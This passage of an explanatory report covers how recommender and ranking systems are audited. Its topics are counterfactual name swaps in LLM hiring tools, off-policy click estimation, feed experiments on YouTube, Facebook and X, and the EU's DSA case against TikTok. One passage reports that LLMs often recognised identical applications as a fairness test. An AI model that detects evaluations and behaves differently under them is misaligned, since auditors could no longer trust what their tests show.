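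A more ambitious method is to change everything in a person's file that depends on the attribute. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020) does this with a model of cause and effect, then ranks people by the resulting scores. If women in an industry get fewer promotions because of their sex, the method would adjust the promotions as well as the name. This is closer to the question people usually have in mind, but the answer depends on the causal model, and employers and applicants may well disagree about how many of the missing promotions were due to discrimination.

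Results from invented profiles may not hold for real ones. The invented profiles at Malt used a vocabulary of 22,000 words, compared with 33,000 in a similar number of real profiles, and only one person checked the rewritten versions. LLMs may also detect that a request is a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four identical applications under different names, the models always ranked them equal and, when asked, usually identified the request as a test of fairness. They rarely identified it as one when the applications differed in quality. An employer can largely avoid these problems by changing the names on its own past applications and running them through a copy of the system that affects nobody's chances. It would need a lawful basis for using the data, and a person should check that the edits changed nothing else.

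### What the overseer learns

A recruiter who read the original list of ten would see Peter in 4th place and find no reason in his file to object. Reading all ten files would not reveal the fault, which is that the software would have ranked him differently under a different name. Local Law 144's impact ratios might not reveal it either. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that such ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions in one study of LLMs, so the researchers changed names and pronouns instead.

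The reruns are useful even if the name doesn't matter. Suppose the employer ranks the same ten people 20 times in shuffled orders, and Finn makes the top five in nine of the runs. Whether he gets an interview then depends largely on the order in which the software received the files. The recruiter could read the file of everyone who makes the shortlist in at least a quarter of the runs, or the provider could combine several runs into one ranking. Bito and colleagues found that combining three shuffled rankings raised Kendall's tau to between 0.72 and 0.80, but took three times as much computation.

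## What would people have seen under a different ranking rule?

Changing a name from Peter to Petra tests how one input affects a ranking. An auditor can also keep the inputs the same and change the ranking rule, for example by removing a boost for paying authors, restoring last month's weights or sorting posts by time.

Whoever runs the system can easily answer part of this question by taking the candidate items from yesterday's visits, ranking them again under the other rule and comparing the lists. An employer can do the same with recruitment software. Suppose the old and new versions each shortlist 40 of last month's 500 applicants, and 32 names appear on both lists. A recruiter can judge the update by reading the eight files shortlisted only by the old version and the eight shortlisted only by the new one, without knowing which are which. At two minutes a file, reading all 16 takes 32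 minutes.

Rerunning the ranking with a different rule shows what would have been on the page, but not how people would have responded, which matters more for a feed.

### Estimating clicks from old records

One way to estimate the response is *inverse propensity scoring*. It uses records of what people did under the old rule, and gives more weight to whatever the new rule would have shown more often:

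$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \cdot \frac{\pi(s_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(s_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records and $r_i$ is the response, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. The system showed $s_i$ in situation $x_i$, which is a particular user and request. The old rule showed $s_i$ with probability $\mu$, and the new rule would show it with probability $\pi$.

Suppose a news site has one slot and two articles, A and B. The old rule shows A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the new rule would reverse these shares. The table covers 1,000 visits under the old rule.

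| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 20% / 80% = 0.25 | 20 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 80% / 20% = 4 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | | 180 |

The old rule got clicks on 12% of visits, and the estimate for the new rule is 18%. The site can make this estimate without showing anyone the new rule's rankings.

The calculation works only if the old rule involved some chance. If the site had always shown A, it would have no clicks on B to reweight. The new rule may choose only what the old rule had some probability of showing. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) describes this condition as necessary for any unbiased estimate of this kind. Many ranking systems sort by score, which gives one list a probability of 1 and every other list 0. A provider can fix this by showing a random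 list in a small share of visits. That is reasonable for news articles but not for emergency calls, where a random order could delay an ambulance.

The system also has to record the probabilities at the time. Someone who knows only that B appeared cannot tell whether its chance was 20% or 2%, which would change the weight by a factor of ten. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs, but these would support this method only if the provider had designed them to include the probabilities.

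### Why whole lists are harder

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If the old rule had shown B 1% of the time, B's weight would be 80, and B would have appeared in about ten of 1,000 visits. Each click on B would add eight percentage points to the estimate.

The weights become very large for whole lists. A page that shows five of 20 articles in order has 1.86 million possible versions. If the old rule picked among them at random and the new rule always showed one particular version, only one visit in 1.86 million, on average, would have shown that version and could be used in the estimate. It is more likely than not that a million visits would include no such visit, and the estimate would then be zero.

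Swaminathan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the value of a page is the sum of what each item contributes in its position. The analyst then needs records of each article in each position (100 combinations in this example) rather than records of every possible list. On data from a commercial search engine, their method was more accurate at moderate sample sizes than ordinary inverse propensity scoring or a model trained to predict users' responses.

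The assumption rules out any effect of one item on another. In the earlier example of dieting posts, the 150th post in a month would count the same as the first. The method is therefore sensible for comparing two page layouts by clicks, but it cannot estimate harm that comes from repetition.

Old records also don't show how the system would react to a change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 of the recommendations a user received. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15%, and some of the increase in engagement lasted for several weeks. According to the paper, the recommender itself adapted to the campaign, which could not have been predicted by reweighting records from before the campaign.

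### Automated accounts on YouTube

Outsiders usually can't see a platform's logs, so many create automated accounts, or bots, that watch videos according to a fixed rule and record what the platform recommends. The results are hard to interpret without a comparison, because even if a bot that always clicks the top recommendation ends up watching extreme videos, a real viewer with the same history might have chosen equally extreme ones without the recommendations.

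In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues chose 125 real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched far-right news. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos as the real person, so that YouTube had the same data about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the first video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage.

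The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. The sidebar adjusted after about 30 more videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90.

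Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. There is good evidence for the moderating effect, at least for someone who accepts recommendations blindly. The claim about preferences is less secure because the real people were using YouTube too, and some of the videos in their histories were probably recommendations they had accepted. If YouTube offers 30 videos and a viewer picks the most extreme, a bot that picks at random will look more moderate, even though YouTube supplied the extreme video. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these people would have watched on YouTube without recommendations.

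It also covers only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce what it called borderline content. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers gave each video its channel's score and left out the 20% of videos that had none.

### The 2020 election on Facebook and Instagram

To learn how a rule affects people's opinions, researchers have to change what real users see. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Some consenting users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the normal algorithm.

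Over three months, users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, their knowledge and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on politics.

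However, the comparison group's "normal" algorithm changed partway through the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), a reply to the experiment, points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Meta called these "break-glass" measures. The original paper did not report them. According to Courthouse News, the experiment's independent observer said that Facebook had publicly announced that it was changing the algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed this widely.

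Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that content from such sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Suppose the share was 100 units in the chronological feed and 59 in the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes alone had cut the algorithmic figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, which is 22% below the chronological figure rather than 41%.

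This is only a rough guide because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the changes did not cover the whole experiment, and a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of their effect. Meta has not published when most of the changes began or what each one did.

Because of the overlap, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook, so it is weak evidence about the ordinary version. The overlap does not show that the usual algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes. The researchers registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no similar duty to register changes to its feed. Anyone who runs such an experiment should insist on a dated list of changes to both versions.

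### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments on Twitter, later X, did not need the company's cooperation. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension in February 2023 to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in a mixed order.

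The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A *standard deviation* measures how much values typically vary, and people often call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) Reading them made users feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. These were immediate reactions to at most 20 tweets, so we can't tell from them whether anyone's opinions changed.

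A longer experiment found that they did, but only in one direction. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the researchers paid American users to spend seven weeks of summer 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. X let users switch between the two, and 76% of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore test the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

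Among users who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning the algorithm off moved people by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. That part of the experiment had three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a significant effect.

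Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. Of the users who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since most people on Facebook had used its algorithm for years before it was turned off for the experiment.

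But people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently. They were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but it could not rule out the effect of other differences, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. About 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed. The findings describe X in 2023, and X has since replaced most of the ranking rule it used then.

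### Reordering posts in the browser

Turning off an algorithm removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, reorders the rest and drops the predictions of what the user will like. If opinions then change, nobody can tell which of these changes was responsible. A browser extension can change a single feature of a feed by reordering posts after the platform sends them and before the user sees them.

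*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X with 1,256 users in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as support for political violence or hatred of the other party. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

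Everyone rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues say that each change is about the size of three years' growth in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the true increase in warmth could be from 0.2 to 4.1 points. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so the increase may not have lasted.

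The researchers found no significant effect on how much people used X or reshared posts. But users who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group. That difference would matter to a platform if it is real, but finding out would take a larger experiment.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger study, in which 9,386 people kept a browser extension on their computers during the 2024 election campaign and afterwards. The extension either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or applied one of five alternative rules. Two rules moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that supporters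 of both parties might value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable sources.

Taken together, the five rules reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Seven of the ten main outcomes, including well-being and knowledge of the news, did not change significantly. With that many outcomes, one could appear significant by chance, but the result for feelings about the parties is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. A ranking rule can probably reduce hostility a little without driving users away.

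Extensions did not reach the platforms' phone apps, and they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If X moved hostile posts down for all its users, people might write fewer of them, so Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger. An experiment on individuals cannot test this. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model of a whole network and estimates that a chronological feed would make political debate less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individuals' hostility to the other party. The two results are compatible, because people's attention can spread across more accounts without changing how they feel about the other side. But in the model, users can see only the prominent accounts they have already reposted, so it leaves out any new accounts they might discover.

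### Choosing the baseline

The *baseline* is the alternative ranking against which an audit measures the actual one. Suppose hostile political posts make up 12% of a feed, but would make up 8% in chronological order, 15% under last year's rule and 5% if users picked the posts themselves. The company can truthfully say that it has cut the share of hostile posts by a fifth, and a critic that the algorithm shows 50% more of them than a chronological feed would, or more than twice as many as users would pick.

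Researchers often choose chronological order for comparison because it is simple and some platforms offer it, but it is also a ranking rule, and it favours whoever posts most often. If a user follows 49 friends who each post once a day and a news agency that posts 50 times, the agency fills about half the feed. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, news organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. We could say that X's algorithm demotes news, or that chronological order promotes organisations that publish all day. We cannot tell from these figures alone which feed is closer to what users would choose.

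Milli and colleagues tried to measure that more directly by building a third feed from the tweets that users said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility to political opponents than the algorithm's choices, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's own views. That would be an improvement to someone worried mainly about hostility, but perhaps not to someone worried about people hearing only their own side.

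The algorithm under review can also change the chronological baseline. After users had spent seven weeks with the algorithm on, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what they would have seen in chronological order. Those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, because the users now followed different accounts. An auditor who compared each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds only at the end would miss this part of the algorithm's effect.

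The best baseline is usually the alternative that someone is considering. A company that wants to change a weight should compare the new rule with the old one. A regulator who suspects that paying authors get too much prominence should compare the current rule with the same rule without the boost for paying authors. Neither comparison shows whether people would be better off without the service. To test that, researchers have paid people to leave, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

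### A regulator's test

A regulator could check a feed without reading its code. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test for any regulation that says a platform should treat two inputs similarly. One of their examples is a requirement that medical advice on COVID-19 should not depend on a user's politics. The test has four steps:

1. The regulator invents two users who differ only in their politics, and asks the platform to produce a feed for each.
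2. It describes each item by numbers, such as how strongly an article recommends vaccination.
3. From these numbers, it estimates the settings of the process that produced each feed. Call the estimates $a$ and $b$.
4. The platform fails if the difference between them, $d = a - b$, is too large:

$$d^{\top} I\, d \geq \frac{2\,\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items in each feed, $r$ is the number of settings and $\epsilon$ is the rate of false accusations the regulator will accept. The *Fisher information* $I$ measures how precisely a feed reveals the settings. The value of $\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$ comes from a standard statistical table and is 3.84 for one setting and a 5% rate of false accusations.

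Suppose each feed has 50 articles, scored from −1 (strongly against vaccination) to 1 (strongly for it). The average is 0.5 for the left-leaning user and 0.3 for the right-leaning one, and the scores within each feed have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average is the only setting, the Fisher information is 1 / 0.5², or 4. The left side of the inequality is then 0.2² × 4 = 0.16, and the right side is 2 / 50 × 3.84 = 0.154. The platform narrowly fails because 0.16 is greater than 0.154.

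Cen and Shah prove that, as feeds get longer, the test wrongly fails a compliant platform at most 5% of the time. With only one setting, it also becomes as good at catching violations as any unbiased test can be. They connect this to users' decisions through the "most gullible user", an imaginary person who absorbs everything in a feed. If the two feeds would not lead even this person to noticeably different decisions, they should not lead anyone more sceptical to do so. The regulator therefore needs no data on real users, and the platform can keep its algorithm secret.

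The guarantee against false accusations applies to one pair of users at a time. A regulator who tested 100 pairs and required every one to pass would almost certainly fail a compliant platform, so it should allow a few failures, as Cen and Shah suggest. The test can also miss real violations. If the true difference in the example were 0.1, the test would detect it only about 17% of the time with feeds of 50 articles. With thousands of articles, the test would fail a platform over a difference too small to matter. A regulator should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference it cares about.

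The proof also assumes that the platform draws each item independently, but real feeds do not work this way. X, for example, lowers an author's second and third posts on a page. Under this assumption the order of the items makes no difference, so two feeds with the same 50 articles in opposite orders would pass. This is a serious gap for a ranking, but the regulator could reduce it by testing only the first ten items, collected over many visits.

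A platform can pass by making its feeds more varied. If the standard deviation in the example rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the left side would fall to 0.11, which is low enough to pass, although the averages would still be 0.2 apart. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because each user would see a wider range of views, and they show that a platform can sometimes comply this way without losing engagement or revenue. But the right-leaning user would still get less advice in favour of vaccination, which is what the regulation was meant to prevent.

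In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) adapt the test to compare a user's actual feed with a baseline feed for the same user, such as posts in chronological order from accounts they follow. They want to avoid having a government decide which content is acceptable, which would be especially difficult under US free speech law. They accept that someone who follows conspiracy theorists would still see conspiracy theories.

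The evidence from X suggests that a feed may also pass the test because the platform's recommendations have already changed whom the user follows, which moves the baseline towards the algorithm's choices. A regulator could guard against this by testing new accounts as well, or by building the baseline only from accounts the user found without a recommendation.

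## How are feeds supervised where Article 14 does not apply?

Article 14 does not cover most feeds, so the companies that run them do not need an overseer who can override what users see. In the EU, the largest feeds come under the Digital Services Act (DSA) instead. The DSA requires companies to look for and reduce harm that their ranking systems could cause, and it gives auditors, regulators and researchers ways to check that they do. These checks cover the system as a whole, and nobody has to approve any particular feed.

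### What the Act requires

Six articles of the DSA directly concern recommender systems. Article 27 applies to all but the smallest platforms, and the other five apply only to very large ones.

| Article | What the platform must do | What this produces |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its ranking, and let users switch if it offers several versions | A passage in the terms and conditions, and a setting |
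| 34 | Assess the risks of its service every year | A risk report |
| 35 | Reduce those risks | Changes to the service |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | An audit report with recommendations |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system without profiling | A second feed |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Outside studies |

Article 34 lists four kinds of *systemic risk*: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections or public security; and harm to public health and minors, including their mental wellbeing. The platform has to consider how the design of its recommender system affects these risks. The assessment can therefore cover harm from repetition, even if no single item is harmful on its own.

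Under Article 35, the measures against these risks must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Platforms have given little evidence that their measures are effective. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared the risk reports that TikTok and Meta published in November 2025 with internal documents from US lawsuits. The risk reports mostly list measures without showing whether they work. Meta reports, for example, that Facebook removed 6.8 million items about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025. This figure could mean that Facebook is catching most of this material, or that there is more of it than before. The court documents show that both companies track use in fine detail, by age and time of night, so they could evidently report much more.

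Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which covers public debate and elections, finds no substantive progress between the first and second sets of reports.

Outsiders could use the data promised under Article 40 to test the companies' claims, but this has been slow to work. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that researchers' data access at TikTok and other platforms did not really work (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

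### What the auditors checked

The yearly audit ought to be the strongest check on a recommender system, because the auditor can demand evidence from inside the company. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing. They read documents, interviewed managers and looked at samples of code or settings at one point in time. These methods are much better suited to a payroll system, which will probably work the same way next month, than to a model that the company keeps retraining.

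YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings that Article 27 requires. It concluded that the settings affected the recommendations, but did not measure by how much. Meta's auditor confirmed that users could find and use the company's setting. A setting that changed one video in 50 could have passed either check. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year.

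Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted the limits of its work, while other platforms got positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG may simply have been stricter about evidence, so the conclusions alone don't show that TikTok's settings were worse. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, blames the lack of common standards, which leaves each firm to define the key terms for itself.

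Article 38 is also hard to audit by inspection. An auditor can see that a feed "without profiling" exists, but not whether the platform has stopped using what it knows about the person. As a counterfactual test, the auditor could give two new accounts opposite viewing histories, switch off profiling on both and compare their feeds. If the feeds differ no more than those of two accounts with no history, the setting probably works. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users in this general way, but none of the audits they studied seems to have done so for Article 38.

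Some gaps in the audits were deliberate. KPMG gave no opinion on one of TikTok's duties to protect minors because the European Commission was already investigating it. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) calls such gaps illegitimate, and also criticises auditors' "surprising reluctance" to test recommender systems and form opinions on them. Skipping the subjects that worry the regulator most seems perverse, especially when an investigation can last for years.

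EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The platforms choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor has some reason not to be much more demanding than its competitors. In the second year, according to an overview by KPMG, auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation, such as the handling of complaints. This doesn't show that recommender systems did better, because it is far easier to check whether a platform answered a complaint than whether a feed harms anyone.

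### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms, and its most important case about a feed concerns TikTok. The Commission opened proceedings on 19 February 2024 and announced a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 that the "For You" feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos, breaches the DSA. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the alleged harm as a "rabbit hole", in which watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image leads to more and more of the same.

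Like most feeds, TikTok treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest. A user who is anxious about their weight may watch a dieting video to the end because it upsets them, and TikTok then recommends more of them.

The investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's own rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials cited trends such as "what I eat in a day", and said that such videos could look harmless alone but do damage through repetition. A moderator who checked them one at a time would have to pass every one. Demoting a few would not help much either, since thousands of similar videos could take their place.

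The European Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess the risk adequately, as Article 34 requires, and of taking measures against it that fell short of Article 35. Neither accusation requires proof that the feed harmed a particular person. This is an advantage over a system of individual complaints, because a user who becomes depressed could hardly show which of 1,000 videos was responsible.

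According to Martin, the investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, studied some 20,000 videos, and consulted psychologists, psychiatrists and design specialists. They did not need the exact algorithm. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for the tests, which is understandable but leaves outsiders unable to judge the result. If each test account watched 200 videos, for example, the 20,000 videos would cover only 100 accounts, enough to show that rabbit holes happen but not how many of TikTok's users fall into one. The internal data may show how many do.

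Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), TikTok's spokesperson also said that the findings distort how the platform works and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience".

The finding is preliminary. TikTok can examine the file and reply in writing, and the European Commission must consult a board of national regulators. It could then adopt a formal decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Ströbele Romero, the process has no fixed deadline, past fines have been far below the maximum, and officials say they want a solution more than a penalty. By early December the Commission had apparently not made a final decision.

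It has, however, asked TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly, according to its press release as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Removing viewing time would probably help people who watch things that upset them. It would help less for someone who likes and shares dieting videos, because those actions also count as interest. Regular testing therefore seems the most valuable of the four demands, if TikTok has to test for repetition and show the results to somebody.

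This finding came two years and eight months after the proceedings started. If TikTok changes its ranking rule as often as X does, the rule kept changing while the investigators were examining it. TikTok's own tests, repeated after each large change, could keep up with the rule, which an investigation cannot do.

### How would anyone know whether dispersion works?

TikTok's main measure against rabbit holes is *dispersion*. Its software is meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that comply with the rules but could become a problem if someone sees them repeatedly. These themes include extreme dieting and stories about mental health. The European Commission considers dispersion ineffective.

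In its 2025 risk report, TikTok rates the risks of "online engagement", which include repeated exposure, as medium-high before its measures and medium after them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that part of the evidence for the lower rating is the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so removal figures cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

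The objection is correct, and it would apply even if TikTok removed every violation. Suppose a user watches 200 videos a day, and 80 of them are about sadness but break no rule. Removing violations would leave all 80 in the feed.

Isola also notes that TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates. Suppose its software allows at most one video in five on a given theme. Two sad videos would never appear in a row, and any page would look varied. A user who watches 200 videos a day could still see 40 sad ones, or 1,200 in a month. Dispersion might therefore work as TikTok intended and still leave most of the harm that concerns the European Commission.

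To find out, TikTok could take a random sample of users and measure what share see more than, say, 100 videos on a sensitive theme in a month. It would then need to compare that share with what it would have been without dispersion. If the share were 2% without dispersion and 1.5% with it, the measure would have cut the share of heavily exposed users by a quarter.

TikTok may already have data of this kind. Martin reports that an internal TikTok review describes a control group of about 10% of users for whom the company withheld a change intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not show that the change would have saved him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok's safety experiment* that two US senators have sent TikTok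 13 questions about the experiment, which involved 15 million people in the United States.

A control group is the best way to measure a safety feature, but it is hard to justify withholding the feature from millions of people for long, particularly if they include children. A small, short trial among consenting adults would be more defensible. TikTok could also rerun the ranking on past visits with dispersion switched off. This would expose nobody to the results, but it would miss how users' later viewing affects the recommendations. Either comparison would give an auditor much better evidence than removals do.

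### The user as overseer

TikTok's reply relies partly on users' control over their own feeds. If users can change what they see, perhaps they can act as their own overseers. They know whether they want to see another video like the last one, which no auditor can measure directly. But they see only their own feed, and nobody trains them for the task.

Few people seem to use optional controls. By March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had set TikTok to filter out particular hashtags or keywords, less than 3% of its well over 100 million users there. As Isola points out, this adoption figure does not measure the filter's effect. A low figure could also mean that most people are content with what they see.

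There is more detailed evidence on tools for limiting screen time. These do not change the order of a feed, but they show how much depends on whether a company switches a tool on for everyone. Chapman and Steinberg give TikTok's figures for 2024, taken from a report by an expert for the people suing the company:

| Tool | Share of users with it on |
|---|---|
| Reminder of a daily time limit, on by default | 77–91% |
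| Breaks from the screen | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |

Between 20% and 59% of users in TikTok's own research said they wanted more such tools, so a lack of demand does not fully explain the low figures. Only 37% knew about the existing ones, and another expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings.

A tool that is on by default can still have little effect. In an undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos telling them to take a break. TikTok's managers had also decided in advance that they would accept a fall of up to 5% from the screen-time tools in the time that minors and heavy users spent on the app. For a teenager who spends four hours a day there, that is 12 minutes. All these figures come from documents that the plaintiffs selected, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to answer.

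Using a control does not guarantee a different feed. Martin reports the European Commission's view that refreshing TikTok's "For You" feed helps only briefly, and that the effect of tapping "not interested" wears off. Bot Mutiny quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the user's choice to see less of something. If a user rejects one dieting video but watches the next nine to the end, the system has nine signals of interest and one of refusal. TikTok sets the weights that determine whether the one refusal counts for more than the nine views.

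Users also cannot tell whether a control works. A lawsuit in New York alleges that TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that did nothing, as part of experiments on their app use and the advertising revenue they brought in. TikTok disputes this, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). Even when a control works, users see only one version of the feed and have to guess what the other would have contained.

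A platform can offer a feed without profiling, as Article 38 requires, and still make it hard to keep. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people who had chosen such a feed to the profiled one when they reopened the app. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve each Dutch user's choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

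The auditors whom Solarova and colleagues studied found that Meta's setting was "directly and easily accessible". Their audits covered the year to June 2024, and Meta may have changed the apps afterwards. But an auditor who checks only that a setting exists would not notice that it resets itself. To find that out, the auditor would have to choose the setting, close the app and reopen it the next day.

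### Should the protection be on by default?

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would apply to nearly all businesses with an online interface. It would ban a list of deceptive designs outright, including those that deliberately make it complicated to refuse something, and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law comes into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

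Article 17 of the proposal deals with features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises EDRi, objects that it mostly requires companies to provide an off switch, which leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from, and compares the likely result to cookie banners. The European Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action preferred to opt in.

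TikTok's figures support the objection. If people respond to an off switch as they did to the optional screen breaks, about 98 or 99 in 100 will keep autoplay on. Many of them may be happy with it, but the people most at risk are often the least able to turn it off. An internal TikTok document describes minors as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". If autoplay were off by default, anyone who enjoys it could still turn it on.

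The same argument is weaker for the ranking itself, because a feed can work without autoplay but has to show posts in some order. If platforms had to switch off profiling by default, they would need another rule, such as showing the newest or most popular posts first. That rule would have its own faults, so it would need the same assessment as the old default. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, for example, people with a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

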